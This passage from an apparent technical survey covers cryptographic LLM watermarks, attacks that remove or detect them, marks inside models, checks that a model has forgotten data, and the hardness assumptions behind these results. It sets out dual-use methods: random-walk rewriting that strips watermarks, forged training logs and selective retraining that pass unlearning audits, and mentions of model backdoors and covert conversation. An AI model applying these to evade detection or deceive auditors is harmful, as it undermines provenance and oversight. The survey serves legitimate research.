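Christ, Golowich and colleagues removed this requirement in 2025. They start with a Reed–Solomon code, in which each codeword lists the values of a low-degree polynomial at n points. The encoder shuffles the positions in a secret order, relabels the possible symbols at each position in a secret way, and replaces a constant fraction of the symbols with random ones. The *permuted codes conjecture* states that the results look random to any efficient observer. Efficient attacks exist if any of the three steps is left out.

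The detector reverses the shuffling and relabelling, then uses a standard decoder. The code contains no short checks for an attacker to guess, so it may resist much longer-running attacks than the parity-check code can. The watermark also survives edits to a constant share of the text, even if the attacker choosing them has the detection key and unlimited computing power. A company could therefore publish the key so that everyone can check for the watermark. The watermark would lose its undetectability, but it would be no easier to remove with edits within that limit.

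However, if each token has α bits of entropy, the theorem guarantees that the watermark survives only up to about α⁷ edits per token, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is one edit in 128 tokens for α = 0.5 and one in ten million for α = 0.1.

This construction requires the secret key for embedding as well as detection. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a binary code that also has a public key and handles edits under the same LPN-type assumptions as Christ and Gunn's. The code uses a random mapping that copies a string bit by bit, repeating some bits. If two strings are k edits apart, their mapped versions usually differ in at most about k² positions, so a code that tolerates substitutions can correct these differences.

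Their code tolerates n^(1−c) edits in a codeword of n bits, for any constant c between 0 and 1, so the tolerated share of edits shrinks as the codeword gets longer. With c = ½, the code tolerates 100 edits in 10,000 bits (1%) and 1,000 edits in a million bits (0.1%). For substitutions alone, Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi (2026) construct a public-key binary code that tolerates any constant share below one sixth.

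Attackers may also learn from watermarked text they have already seen. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to attackers who study earlier codewords before choosing their changes. According to Christ, Golowich and colleagues, a simple modification of the original code protects against efficient attackers who can do this and also query the detector.

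### Security at the length of a real answer

These theorems describe what happens as codewords grow, but a chatbot's answer has a limited length. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, attacked the parity-check code at the parameters existing watermarking systems use. In some cases, they could detect the watermark without the secret key in about 2²² (four million) operations, which take an ordinary computer well under a second.

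Another of their attacks identifies which bits the encoder flipped and adds just enough further errors to defeat the detector. For this attack to require at least 2¹²⁸ operations, codewords would have to be longer than 2²⁴ bits (16.8 million). Wang and colleagues assumed that current language models output at most 2¹⁵ tokens (about 33,000). They also found that text of reasonable quality from the model DeepSeek had too little entropy for the original detector to work at all. Images offer more room for a watermark, so the method is more practical there.

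The permuted code has held up better so far. *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (Liu and Sakzad, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes codewords from random strings without the key. Two different polynomials of degree below k can agree at no more than k − 1 points, so two codewords agree in slightly different numbers of positions than two random strings do. Shuffling and relabelling affect both codewords in the same way, so they do not change this number. The attacker compares all pairs of answers and adds up the evidence.

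For 300-word answers from GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, two older language models, the test needs between 2²⁹ and 2⁵⁸ answers watermarked with the same key. Even 2²⁹ is more than 500 million, and the number of pairs to compare is far larger. An attacker is unlikely to collect that many answers, but both figures are well below the usual security target of 2¹²⁸. To reach that target against this one test, answers would have to be about 1,000 to 1,600 words long for GPT-2 and 3,500 to 4,400 for Llama-2-7B. The result does not refute the permuted codes conjecture, because the work the test requires still grows faster than any polynomial.

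### An attacker who may rewrite everything

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the output noticeably worse. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the attacker can reliably score the quality of an answer to a given prompt, up to the level of the watermarked model's own answers. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes to an answer that have a reasonable chance of preserving its quality and that, when repeated, can eventually turn it into any other good answer. For example, the attacker could delete a few words and have a small open model fill the gap.

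The attack is a random walk:

1. Start with the watermarked answer.
2. Make a small random change.
3. Keep the change if the new text scores at least as well as the original answer, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the text no longer depends on where the walk started.

After enough steps, the distribution of the text depends on the prompt, the required quality and the method of making changes, but not on the watermarking key. A usable detector must almost never flag text unrelated to its key, or it would often label human writing as AI-generated, so it will almost never flag the result of the walk. If the detector wrongly flags one text in a million and the walk ends within a total variation distance of 0.01 from its long-run distribution, the detector catches the attacker at most about 1% of the time.

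The attacker can change the meaning of the text. A student who wants to hide that a model wrote an essay needs only a different essay that earns the same grade. The attacker does not need the key, the details of the watermark or a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

How long the walk takes depends on how quickly it forgets its starting point. The number of steps is at most of order

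(1/(1 − g)) · log(1/(π·ε)),

where g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of transition probabilities, π is the long-run probability of the least likely text, and ε is the permitted distance from the long-run distribution. The logarithm is manageable. If there were 2³⁰⁰ acceptable texts, all equally likely, it would be about 213 for ε = 0.01. But g could be so close to 1 that the walk takes far too long, and nobody can calculate it for real text.

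Two other arguments reach similar conclusions without a random walk. Christ, Gunn and Zamir prove that an attacker can remove any undetectable watermark if the model's interface lets users supply the beginning of an answer. The attacker requests one word at a time, using about one new query per word and supplying the words collected so far. A tester could repeat any such query many times and measure how often each word appears, so an undetectable scheme must give each word almost exactly the probability it would have without the watermark, even after the key is fixed. Text assembled from these words therefore contains no usable trace of the key.

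*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves that no image watermark can be both undetectable and perfectly robust if its detector also recognises marked images and rejects unmarked ones. Perfect robustness means that the detector still accepts a marked image after any change that preserves its quality. If the watermark is undetectable, no efficient test of quality can distinguish images marked with different keys. A perfectly robust detector would therefore have to accept images marked with someone else's key. The argument mainly shows how demanding this definition of robustness is, since replacing the whole image counts as a change.

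### Does the random walk work in practice?

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on three kinds of watermark in text from Llama-2-7B. The detector's average score, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary text, fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. All three final scores were below 1.645, the usual threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%. GPT-4 compared the rewritten texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no clear preference, and gave average scores between −0.09 and −0.07.

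In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) questioned both assumptions. To test whether the walk's result stops depending on its starting point, they took two answers to the same prompt, ran the attack on one and asked a language model which answer the result came from. They repeated this test 4,555 times, using seven ways of changing text and up to 1,000 steps. Llama-3.1-70B identified the right origin in all but 53 cases, and two other models resolved the rest. None of the walks had come close to its long-run distribution.

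A test of the assumption about quality compared automatic judges with people's ratings of 795 altered texts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Such errors accumulate over hundreds of steps.

The attack removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average. Human reviewers then judged about 60% of the successful results to be worse than the originals, which reduced the success rate to 10.5%.

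These results show that the theorem's assumptions did not hold for the attacks tested, but they are weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. A story can lose its watermark and still keep its plot, so an attacker doesn't need the random walk to erase every trace of the original text. The texts that lost their watermark in the attack were just as traceable to their originals as the texts that kept it.

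The average of 10.5% also includes many methods that a sensible attacker would not choose. Against the three watermarks in the study, the best method succeeded about 18%, 23% and 49% of the time after human review. These figures are rough because the ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method. None of the three watermarks was based on a pseudorandom code.

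The judges in the study were models from 2024 and early 2025, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate an attacker's judge could be in late 2026. Zhang and colleagues expected both of their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also object that a walk that never accepts a drop in quality may be unable to get from one good text to another, a problem that better judges would not solve. If one story resembles *Star Wars* and another *The Lord of the Rings*, most mixtures of the two would be worse than either. The theorem assumes that a path of good texts exists. If there isn't one, an attacker could still get from one text to the other by accepting a temporary drop in quality or making larger changes.

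### Why limited robustness and certain removal are compatible

The theorems about pseudorandom codes and the theorem about random walks give attackers very different powers.

| | What the attacker knows | What the attacker may do | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | Everything except the key | Query the model efficiently | The attacker cannot tell whether there is a watermark |
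| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Everything, including the detection key | Make a limited share of edits, with unlimited computing power | The watermark survives |
| Zhang and colleagues | The prompt and the answer | Make any number of changes that preserve quality | The watermark disappears if the walk forgets its start |

Suppose a watermark in a 300-word letter can survive changes to 1% of the words. An attacker who changes only three words cannot remove it, even with the key and a supercomputer. Changing 200 words can remove it without either, provided the letter remains good enough for its purpose. Christ, Golowich and colleagues limit the number of edits because a sufficiently capable attacker could write a new answer.

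If a watermark detector flags the applicant's letter, the bank has strong evidence that the model wrote it, because the detector almost never flags unrelated text. If the detector finds nothing, the bank cannot tell whether the applicant wrote the letter, edited the model's text heavily or used a model without a watermark.

### Traces of removal

An attacker who removes a watermark usually wants the result to pass as ordinary content. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) tested whether images still pass as ordinary after six removal methods, including an image version of the random walk. They trained a separate detector to recognise the output of each method. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed images.

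They then checked whether each of the same 750 images from five of the methods had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and avoided the detector for that method. Only one image, from the random walk, passed all three tests. A method called UnMarker removed the watermark from all 150 of its images and kept them all close to the originals, but the detector caught every one. The random walk also removed every watermark, but it kept only 64 of its 150 images close enough to the original.

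The detectors had a considerable advantage because they were trained on many examples of the method they were meant to detect. Ordinary processing made detection harder. When UnMarker's images were resaved as JPEGs, the detector caught only 70% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. An attacker who knew one of the detectors could alter nearly all images to evade it, but a newly trained detector identified the altered images perfectly.

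A trace of removal is also weaker evidence than a watermark. If the watermark is undetectable, no efficient test without the key can distinguish a watermarked image that went through a removal tool from an unwatermarked one from the same model that did, so the trace shows only that someone used the tool. Ordinary edits that people make for innocent reasons, such as cropping and resizing, can also remove a watermark based on a pseudorandom code.

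Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that an attack need not leave traces. They model an image as content, which the attacker must preserve, and fine detail, which may vary. If the attacker could replace the detail with a fresh sample from its distribution in unmarked images with the same content, the result would be distributed exactly like an unmarked image, and even an observer with the key and unlimited computing power could find no trace. Nobody knows how to sample the detail this way for real image generators, but attackers might come closer as generators improve. The study did not cover text.

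### Marks inside the model

A developer may also want to mark a model so that it can recognise a stolen copy. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), by Grzegorz Gluch, Berkant Turan, Sai Ganesh Nagarajan and Sebastian Pokutta, studies such marks for classifiers. In their definition, the owner keeps a set of test inputs that look like ordinary ones, and recognises a copy by its mistakes on them. Anyone who starts from the marked classifier gets many of these inputs wrong, even after trying to remove the mark, while someone who trains a classifier independently gets most of them right.

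They prove that every learning task allows at least one of the following:

- a watermark of this kind
- an *adversarial defence*, which either answers such inputs correctly or flags them as suspicious
- a *transferable attack*, which efficiently produces ordinary-looking inputs that fool every efficient defender, including one who trains a new classifier

The proof models the problem as a game between an owner, who chooses a classifier and test inputs, and a defender, who must answer them. If the defender has a winning strategy, that strategy is an adversarial defence. Otherwise, the owner can find inputs that defeat everyone who starts from the marked classifier. If independently trained classifiers get these inputs right, the owner has a watermark, and if they fail too, the owner has a transferable attack. The paper uses fully homomorphic encryption to construct a task with a transferable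 attack, so this last case does occur.

The theorem does not show which of the three a given task allows, though tasks with a bounded VC dimension, for example, always have a defence. The watermark is unremovable only for attackers with too little computing time to train a good classifier themselves, since anyone with more time could discard the stolen classifier and train a new one.

Watermarking is harder when a model's weights are published. Anyone who runs the model controls how it chooses words, and can leave out any watermark that the developer's program would have added at that stage. The watermark therefore has to be in the weights, where an attacker can change it. For example, a developer can plant a secret in a model's first layer to prove the model's origin, but a small amount of random noise may erase it.

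In 2024, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn, Tal Malkin and Mariana Raykova proposed a watermark for open language models that slightly changes the weights and shows up in the text. They proved that attackers cannot remove it without lowering the quality of the text, but only under assumptions that limit what the attackers know. No watermark in open weights is known to withstand every efficient attacker who wants to keep the model useful. Whether unremovable watermarks of any kind exist is an open problem, according to Vaikuntanathan's *Cryptography and AI*.

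## Can anyone verify that a model has forgotten data?

People who ask a company to delete their data want no trace of it to remain in the company's models. Suppose a former customer invokes the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law and asks the bank's supplier to remove their repayment history from the loan classifier. The supplier may prefer to do nothing, because retraining costs money and can lower accuracy, so the customer, or an auditor acting for them, needs to check whether it complied.

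### What it means to forget

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain training data. Exact unlearning requires the new model to have the same probability distribution as one retrained from scratch on the remaining data. Retraining meets this requirement by definition but takes a lot of computation. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. One of them, amnesiac unlearning, records the change each batch of data makes to the weights and later subtracts the changes made by the deleted data. Some indirect influence remains, because every later update started from weights that the deleted data had already changed.

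*Certified removal* puts a limit on what may remain. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, restate the definition, which Guo and colleagues introduced. For every set W of possible models, it requires

Pr(unlearned model in W) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model in W) + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.1, even an auditor with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most 0.05 in telling an unlearned model from a retrained one. At ε = 1 the limit is 0.46, and at ε = 5 it is 0.99, which is almost no protection.

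Both definitions compare distributions, but the auditor usually receives a single model and does not know what retraining would have produced. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) therefore calls definitions based on retraining generally impossible to audit. It proposes replacing them with an independence condition that an auditor can test statistically. This condition, combined with a requirement that the model stay useful, implies a form of approximate unlearning.

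### One model, two possible histories

If two customers have identical records and one asks for deletion, the supplier could have obtained exactly the same model from the other's record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem can arise even when the records differ.

Most networks learn by gradient descent on small batches of data. Each step changes the weights w to

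w − (η/b) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w, xᵢ),

where b is the number of examples in the batch, ∇ℓ(w, xᵢ) is the gradient of the loss on example xᵢ, and η sets the size of the step. Only the average over the batch matters, and different batches can have nearly the same average.

A supplier might try to prove that it retrained a model without the deleted data by providing a training log, which lists the weights and the batch at every step. The auditor recomputes each step and accepts it if the result is within a small tolerance of the recorded weights. Some tolerance is usually necessary because processors round numbers differently. *Forging* a log means replacing the batches that contain the deleted data with others that give almost the same updates. The forged log omits the deleted data even though the supplier has not changed the model.

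Thudi and colleagues prove that forgeries exist for any tolerance above zero. If examples come from one distribution, the average update over a batch of b examples differs from its expected value by more than r with probability at most σ²/(br²), where σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary. Two large batches therefore usually give updates within 2r of each other, even if they share no examples. So for almost every dataset, some larger dataset containing it can be forged using entirely different data.

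This proof may require enormous batches. If σ is 0.01 and r is one in a million, the bound is uninformative until a batch has more than 100 million examples. Forging worked with far smaller batches in experiments on a small network for handwritten digits. Thudi and colleagues used batches of 1,000 images to replace steps containing a given image, and the error was about 10⁻⁶. When they restricted the replacements to 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

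Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only one claim about unlearning, that the supplier ran a particular algorithm. Their argument defeats any definition that refers only to the weights of one model. It is weaker against certified removal, which requires that honest retraining be about as likely as the removal procedure to produce a given model. A forged log shows only that the remaining data could have produced the model. Thudi and colleagues reply that a supplier could adjust how often it picks each batch until the distributions match as well, but honest retraining does not pick batches that way. An auditor with a single model still cannot check a statement about probabilities, so verifying certified removal also requires evidence that the supplier ran the certified algorithm.

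### Is forging as easy as it looks?

Later work disputes how well forging works in practice. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no other set of training examples could have produced a given training step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every step the researchers sampled. Because the result concerns exact forgery, it helps an auditor who accepts no error, which is reasonable if the auditor can rerun the training with the original hardware, software and random seeds.

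In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) consider this too strict when the original hardware is unavailable. They measured how much honest recomputations differ and compared those differences with the errors of existing forging methods. They used four small networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights.

| What the forger replaces | Number format | Forging error relative to the largest honest error |
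|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| Whole batch | bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format | About 100 times as large |
| One example | 32-bit or float16 | From 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | From equally large to 10 times as large |

An auditor who sets the tolerance well would therefore catch most of these forgeries. The ones the auditor misses still matter, because a deletion request often concerns a single record. Forging one example is easiest when the model already fits it well, because the example then hardly affects the update. But to remove a record from the whole log, the forger has to succeed at every step that used it, including early steps where its influence was large.

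Setting the tolerance is also difficult. For the digit network, recomputing on the same type of graphics processor gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, but switching to another type gave errors of up to 10⁻⁶. An auditor who sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ may reject an honest supplier with different hardware, while a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows errors about as large as those Thudi and colleagues reported for their forgeries.

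A forger who found a different batch that produces exactly the same update would pass the check at any tolerance. Suliman and colleagues prove that no such batch exists for fully connected networks if each batch contains one example. With larger batches, there can be infinitely many matches. A sufficient condition is db > h(d + b), where d is the number of input values, b is the batch size, and h is the size of the first hidden layer. For 784-pixel images and 100 hidden neurons, batches of 115 or more meet this condition.

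These solutions generally aren't valid images, because pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Nobody knows an efficient way to find valid ones, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that the search may be infeasible even for very simple models.

### Two kinds of check and how they failed

Even if old logs are hard to forge, a supplier can still deceive an auditor by retraining dishonestly. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing checks on retraining into two types. In *backdoor verification*, data owners put marked examples with false labels into their own data before training. After requesting deletion, they test whether the marks still affect the model's answers. In *reproducing verification*, the supplier provides a log of the retraining and the auditor recomputes it.

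The researchers tested two dishonest procedures. In the first, called selective retraining here, the supplier leaves out the deleted data but picks batches from the remaining data that imitate the deleted data's effect. In the second, the supplier edits the log of the original training. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the model's F1 score on the images to be deleted in a separate experiment, where they made up 10% of the training images.

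| | Error when the auditor recomputes the log | Chance of passing the backdoor test | F1 score on deleted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing deleted | No retraining log | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 100.0% |
| Honest retraining | None | 0.998 | 83.6% |
| Selective retraining | None | 0.997 | 82.4% to 83.8% |
| Edited log | Mostly below 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 100.0% |

Selective retraining passed both checks. Recomputing the log confirms that each step is correct and that no batch contains deleted data, but it does not test whether the supplier chose the batches at random. The backdoor test failed to detect selective retraining because the supplier imitated each marked example using genuine examples of the class named in its false label, so the model never learned to associate the mark with that class.

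The edited log kept everything the original model had learned about the deleted images, but the backdoor test caught it almost every time. An auditor who set a sensible error tolerance would probably catch it too, since Suliman and colleagues found errors of at most about 10⁻⁶ in honest 32-bit training.

These experiments prove that passing both checks does not establish honest retraining. They give much less evidence that a supplier can pass both and still keep the benefit of the deleted data. On CIFAR-10, selective retraining scored about the same on the deleted images as honest retraining. The difference was clearest on handwritten digits, where one version of selective retraining scored 98.2% and honest retraining 96.4%. Zhang and colleagues report larger benefits for the supplier when the deleted data comes mostly from certain classes. Selective retraining was also slightly slower than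 honest retraining, so a supplier would not use it to save computing time.

Backdoor verification has practical limits even when the supplier is honest. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, point out that it covers only examples that someone marked before training, and that later fine-tuning or pruning can erase the marks. They propose reconstructing training examples from the weights before and after unlearning and comparing the two sets. This avoids marking the data, but a trusted third party needs access to the model. An example's absence from the second set also doesn't prove that the model forgot it, because the reconstruction may have failed to recover it.

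### Is this cryptographic hardness?

None of the works cited here reduces unlearning verification to LWE, LPN or any other standard hard problem. If the same weights could have come from training with or without a customer's record, no amount of computing can reveal from the weights which happened. The auditor would need information about how the model was trained. In backdoor detection, by contrast, an auditor with unlimited time could find the secret direction in the CLWE backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the weights determine it.

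The one hardness conjecture in this debate, that finding valid batches with identical updates is infeasible, would help the auditor, because a supplier could not then forge a log that passes an exact check. Baluta describes an unforgeable training step as "collision-resistant", a cryptographic term for functions where nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output. But Baluta and colleagues check individual steps for this property instead of deriving it from a general assumption. Suliman and colleagues likewise do not support their conjecture with a reduction from a known hard problem.

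A hardness theorem might still exist for a narrower question, such as whether the weights contain a hidden copy of the deleted records. If the copy were encrypted, an efficient auditor without the key could not distinguish it from random digits in a model that contains no such copy. But this theorem would cover only hidden storage, and unlearning is mainly about how the deleted data influences the model's behaviour.

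Researchers also disagree about what a supplier should have to achieve. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that imitating perfect retraining can endanger people who did not ask for deletion. Their attack reconstructs the remaining data for certain tasks that are secure as long as nobody deletes anything.

Recomputing a result exactly after each deletion can leak information about the remaining records. Suppose a bank publishes the median income of its customers and recomputes it exactly after every deletion. Someone who controls many fake high-income accounts could delete them two at a time. The median would move down through the incomes of real customers, revealing them one by one. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, argue that protecting deleted records requires protecting the existing ones too. Perfect retraining may therefore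 be an unsafe definition of forgetting, even if an auditor can confirm that it happened.

### Proving that an agreed procedure ran

If only the procedure can be audited, the supplier can be required to prove that it followed the procedure. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a cryptographic way to do this. The supplier and its users first agree on a training algorithm and an unlearning algorithm. In each later round, the supplier adds or deletes records, updates the model and publishes short fingerprints of the model, the training records and the deleted records, computed with a collision-resistant hash function.

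The supplier also publishes a SNARK, a short proof that it carried out a computation correctly. The proof covers three facts:

- The supplier used the agreed algorithm to update the model.
- No record is on both the training list and the deleted list.
- The deleted list has lost none of its earlier entries.

Each person who requested deletion also receives a proof that their record is on the deleted list. The two lists share no records, so that record cannot be on the training list.

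A single proof at the time of deletion would not be enough, because the supplier could add the record back the next day. In the security game, a dishonest supplier therefore wins if all its proofs pass and a record it proved deleted in one round is in the training data in a later round.

The auditor sees only fingerprints of the datasets, so the definition needs another way to refer to the datasets themselves. It requires every efficient supplier to have an *extractor*, an algorithm that receives the same inputs and random choices as the supplier and outputs the datasets the supplier used.

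Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that an efficient supplier wins with at most negligible probability if the SNARK is secure and the hash function is collision-resistant. The argument has four steps:

1. The security of the SNARK guarantees that an extractor can recover the datasets behind the proofs.
2. Collision resistance prevents the supplier from using one fingerprint for two different datasets.
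3. A record on the deleted list must stay there, because each proof shows that the list keeps its earlier entries.
4. The last proof shows that the two lists do not overlap, so the record cannot be in the training data.

In this theorem the hardness assumptions protect the auditor, whereas in the backdoor theorems they protect the attacker.

Each record carries an identifier, but the guarantee does not stop the supplier from adding the same repayment history again under an invented customer's name. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open, because a real new customer might have the same data. Their system also does not prove that the supplier uses the updated model to answer queries.

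A more basic limit is that the game covers only which records are on the training list, not how they influence the model. If the parties agree to use amnesiac unlearning, the supplier can give a valid proof even though the deleted record still influences the model indirectly.

Zhang and colleagues classify this system as reproducing verification and argue that selective retraining can defeat such checks even at zero tolerance. Whether the attack works here depends on what the parties agreed. The system treats training as deterministic and can take any random seed from the public settings. If the seed fixes the order of the batches, the supplier cannot choose batches to imitate deleted data. But Eisenhofer and colleagues let the supplier generate the public settings, so the auditor should help choose the seed, as when rerunning an agent to check its messages.

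The proofs were slow in 2022, even for tiny models. For a linear regression on 100 records with 10 features each, proving the training took about four and a half minutes on a server with 256 GB of memory, and checking the proof took a minute and a half. Proving the deletion of 10 records took about five minutes with retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds with amnesiac unlearning and 53 seconds with a method that trains the model to do worse on the deleted records. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, proving the training took 24 minutes. Faster proofs of training would reduce these times but would not close the gaps in the guarantee.

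### Testing the unlearning algorithm itself

A valid proof that the supplier ran an algorithm is useful only if the algorithm removes the data's influence. Researchers can test this because they know which data they trained on and deleted. They usually use a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to predict whether an example was in its training data. But an attack's raw success rate can be misleading, since even models retrained without the deleted data do not always get the best score.

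Tu and colleagues correct this with a version of the auditing game. They randomly divide a dataset into data to keep, data to delete and unused data, with the last two groups equal in size. They train a model on the data to keep and the data to delete, then apply the unlearning method to remove the latter. An attacker receives the resulting model and examples from either the deleted or the unused group, and guesses which group they came from. The *unlearning quality* is 1 minus the best advantage of any efficient attacker, averaged over all possible divisions.

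Retraining always scores exactly 1, because every example is equally likely to be in either group and a retrained model was trained on neither. Averaging over all divisions is impractical, so Tu and colleagues use two, the second of which swaps the deleted and unused groups. An attacker who always calls a particular example "deleted" is then right once and wrong once. With two unrelated divisions, an attacker could memorise some assignments and appear to succeed even against retraining.

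The measure takes its form from cryptography but uses no hardness assumption. Nobody can try every efficient attacker, so scores based on known attacks are only upper limits on the true quality, and an algorithm with a high score may have faced only weak attacks. In tests on CIFAR-10, a model that had unlearned nothing still scored 0.587.

Certified removal guarantees a quality of at least 4(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) − 1. For negligible δ, this bound is 0.90 at ε = 0.1 and falls to zero when ε reaches about 1.1. The experiments confirmed that quality tends to fall as ε rises, but they used privacy settings with ε of 50 or more, where the formula gives no guarantee.

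An auditor can also use the definition of certified removal to refute a developer's claim about ε. Suppose a test flags 60% of the models that an unlearning algorithm produces and only 10% of retrained ones. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8, so a developer who claims ε = 0.1 is wrong. Passing such a test does not prove that an algorithm forgets, because a better test might still distinguish its models from retrained ones.

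## How secure are the assumptions behind these results?

Nobody has proved any of the cryptographic assumptions behind these theorems. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP. Cryptographers trust the assumptions because many people have tried and failed to break them, and because breaking some of them would also break others. In 2026, AI systems began producing new attacks quickly, so the failure of past attempts is weaker evidence than it used to be.

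### Which result needs which assumption

The last column shows whether anyone knows an efficient attack that would run on a large quantum computer.

| Result | What the proof assumes | Known quantum attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, black-box auditor | One-way functions | No |
| Backdoor in random Fourier features | CLWE | No |
| Backdoors in random ReLU networks and edited image classifiers | Sparse PCA | No |
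| Backdoors in obfuscated networks, and circuits that no efficient defender can protect | iO and one-way functions | Yes, on the best-founded versions of iO |
| Statistically close backdoor: hard to notice | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Statistically close backdoor: useful only to its owner | LWE or similar lattice problems | No |
| Prompt filters faster than the model, and output filters | Time-lock puzzles | Yes, on the 1996 puzzle |
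| Stronger prompt filters | One-way functions or public-key encryption | No |
| Hidden conversation without a shared key | LPN with sparse secrets | No |
| Undetectable watermark for unedited text | One-way functions | No |
| Watermark based on secret parity checks | LPN against attacks of about 2^√n steps, or LPN and planted XOR | No |
| Watermark that survives a constant share of edits | Permuted codes conjecture | No |

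Unlearning verification has no row, because no theorem derives its difficulty from a standard hard problem.

In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed iO from several well-studied assumptions. A large quantum computer could break one of them, an assumption about elliptic curves with a special kind of map. Other proposals for iO avoid such curves but use newer assumptions.

### The problems in more detail

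Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, gives a precise version of LWE. For a secret s of n numbers, the modulus is q = n². The solver receives a random matrix A with M rows and n columns, and a vector b with M entries. Either b is random, or

b = As + e mod q,

where the entries of e are random errors of order √n. The solver has to say which. For n = 1,000, the modulus is a million, the errors are of order 32 and there are 22,020 equations. Without the errors, ordinary elimination would recover s from about 1,000 equations.

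The weakest version of the assumption rules out polynomial-time algorithms, and the CLWE backdoor needs only this level of hardness. Vardi uses two stronger versions. One rules out algorithms that take at most about 2^(n^β) steps, for some constant β between ½ and 1. The other rules out every algorithm whose running time is 2^o(n), meaning the exponent grows more slowly than n.

Either of Vardi's versions implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn decision trees with up to N leaves on N-bit inputs when the inputs can follow any distribution. This limits the voting defence of Christiano and colleagues, which is efficient only when the defender can efficiently learn how the model normally behaves. The theorem does not show whether such trees can be learned from uniformly random inputs.

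LPN has the same form with q = 2, and each error bit is 1 with a fixed probability. In the sparse version, s contains only k ones. Sparse secrets are useful for key exchange because fewer noisy bits are added together, which makes the sum more reliable, but they are also easier to guess. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2⁷⁸ possible secrets, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if s can be any 1,000-bit string.

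In sparse PCA, the solver sees vectors with d entries each, and the hidden direction has k non-zero entries. When k is well below √d, about k·ln(d)/θ² vectors contain enough information to detect the direction, but the known efficient methods need about k²/θ². For d = 100,000, k = 100 and θ = ½, these formulas give about 4,600 and 40,000 vectors, ignoring constant factors and, for the second figure, logarithmic factors. The assumption is that no efficient method works when the number of vectors is between these two thresholds.

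Planted clique, which implies the hardness of sparse PCA, has a similar gap. In a random graph with a million vertices, the largest group in which all the vertices are connected to each other has fewer than 40 members. A planted group of 100 is therefore detectable in principle, but the known efficient methods need a group of around 1,000. Trying every set of about 2 log₂ n vertices solves the problem in n^O(log n) steps. This quasi-polynomial running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ, so planted clique can never be as hard as people believe LWE to be.

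The owner's advantage in the statistically close backdoor depends on the symmetric perceptron problem. Given an m-by-n matrix A of standard Gaussian numbers, the solver must find a non-zero vector x of small integers for which every entry of Ax is tiny. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* compares how small the entries can be with how small an efficient algorithm can make them. For n = 10,000 and m = 500, a random x gives entries of around 100. Some vectors of +1s and −1s bring every entry down to about 0.0001, as does the owner's planted vector. The best known efficient algorithm only reaches about 22, ignoring constants, and no efficient algorithm gets much below 1 if the hardest lattice problems are infeasible.

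Solving the 1996 time-lock puzzle means computing x^(2^t) mod N, where N is the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), and the assumption is that nobody else has a shortcut.

### Which assumptions imply others

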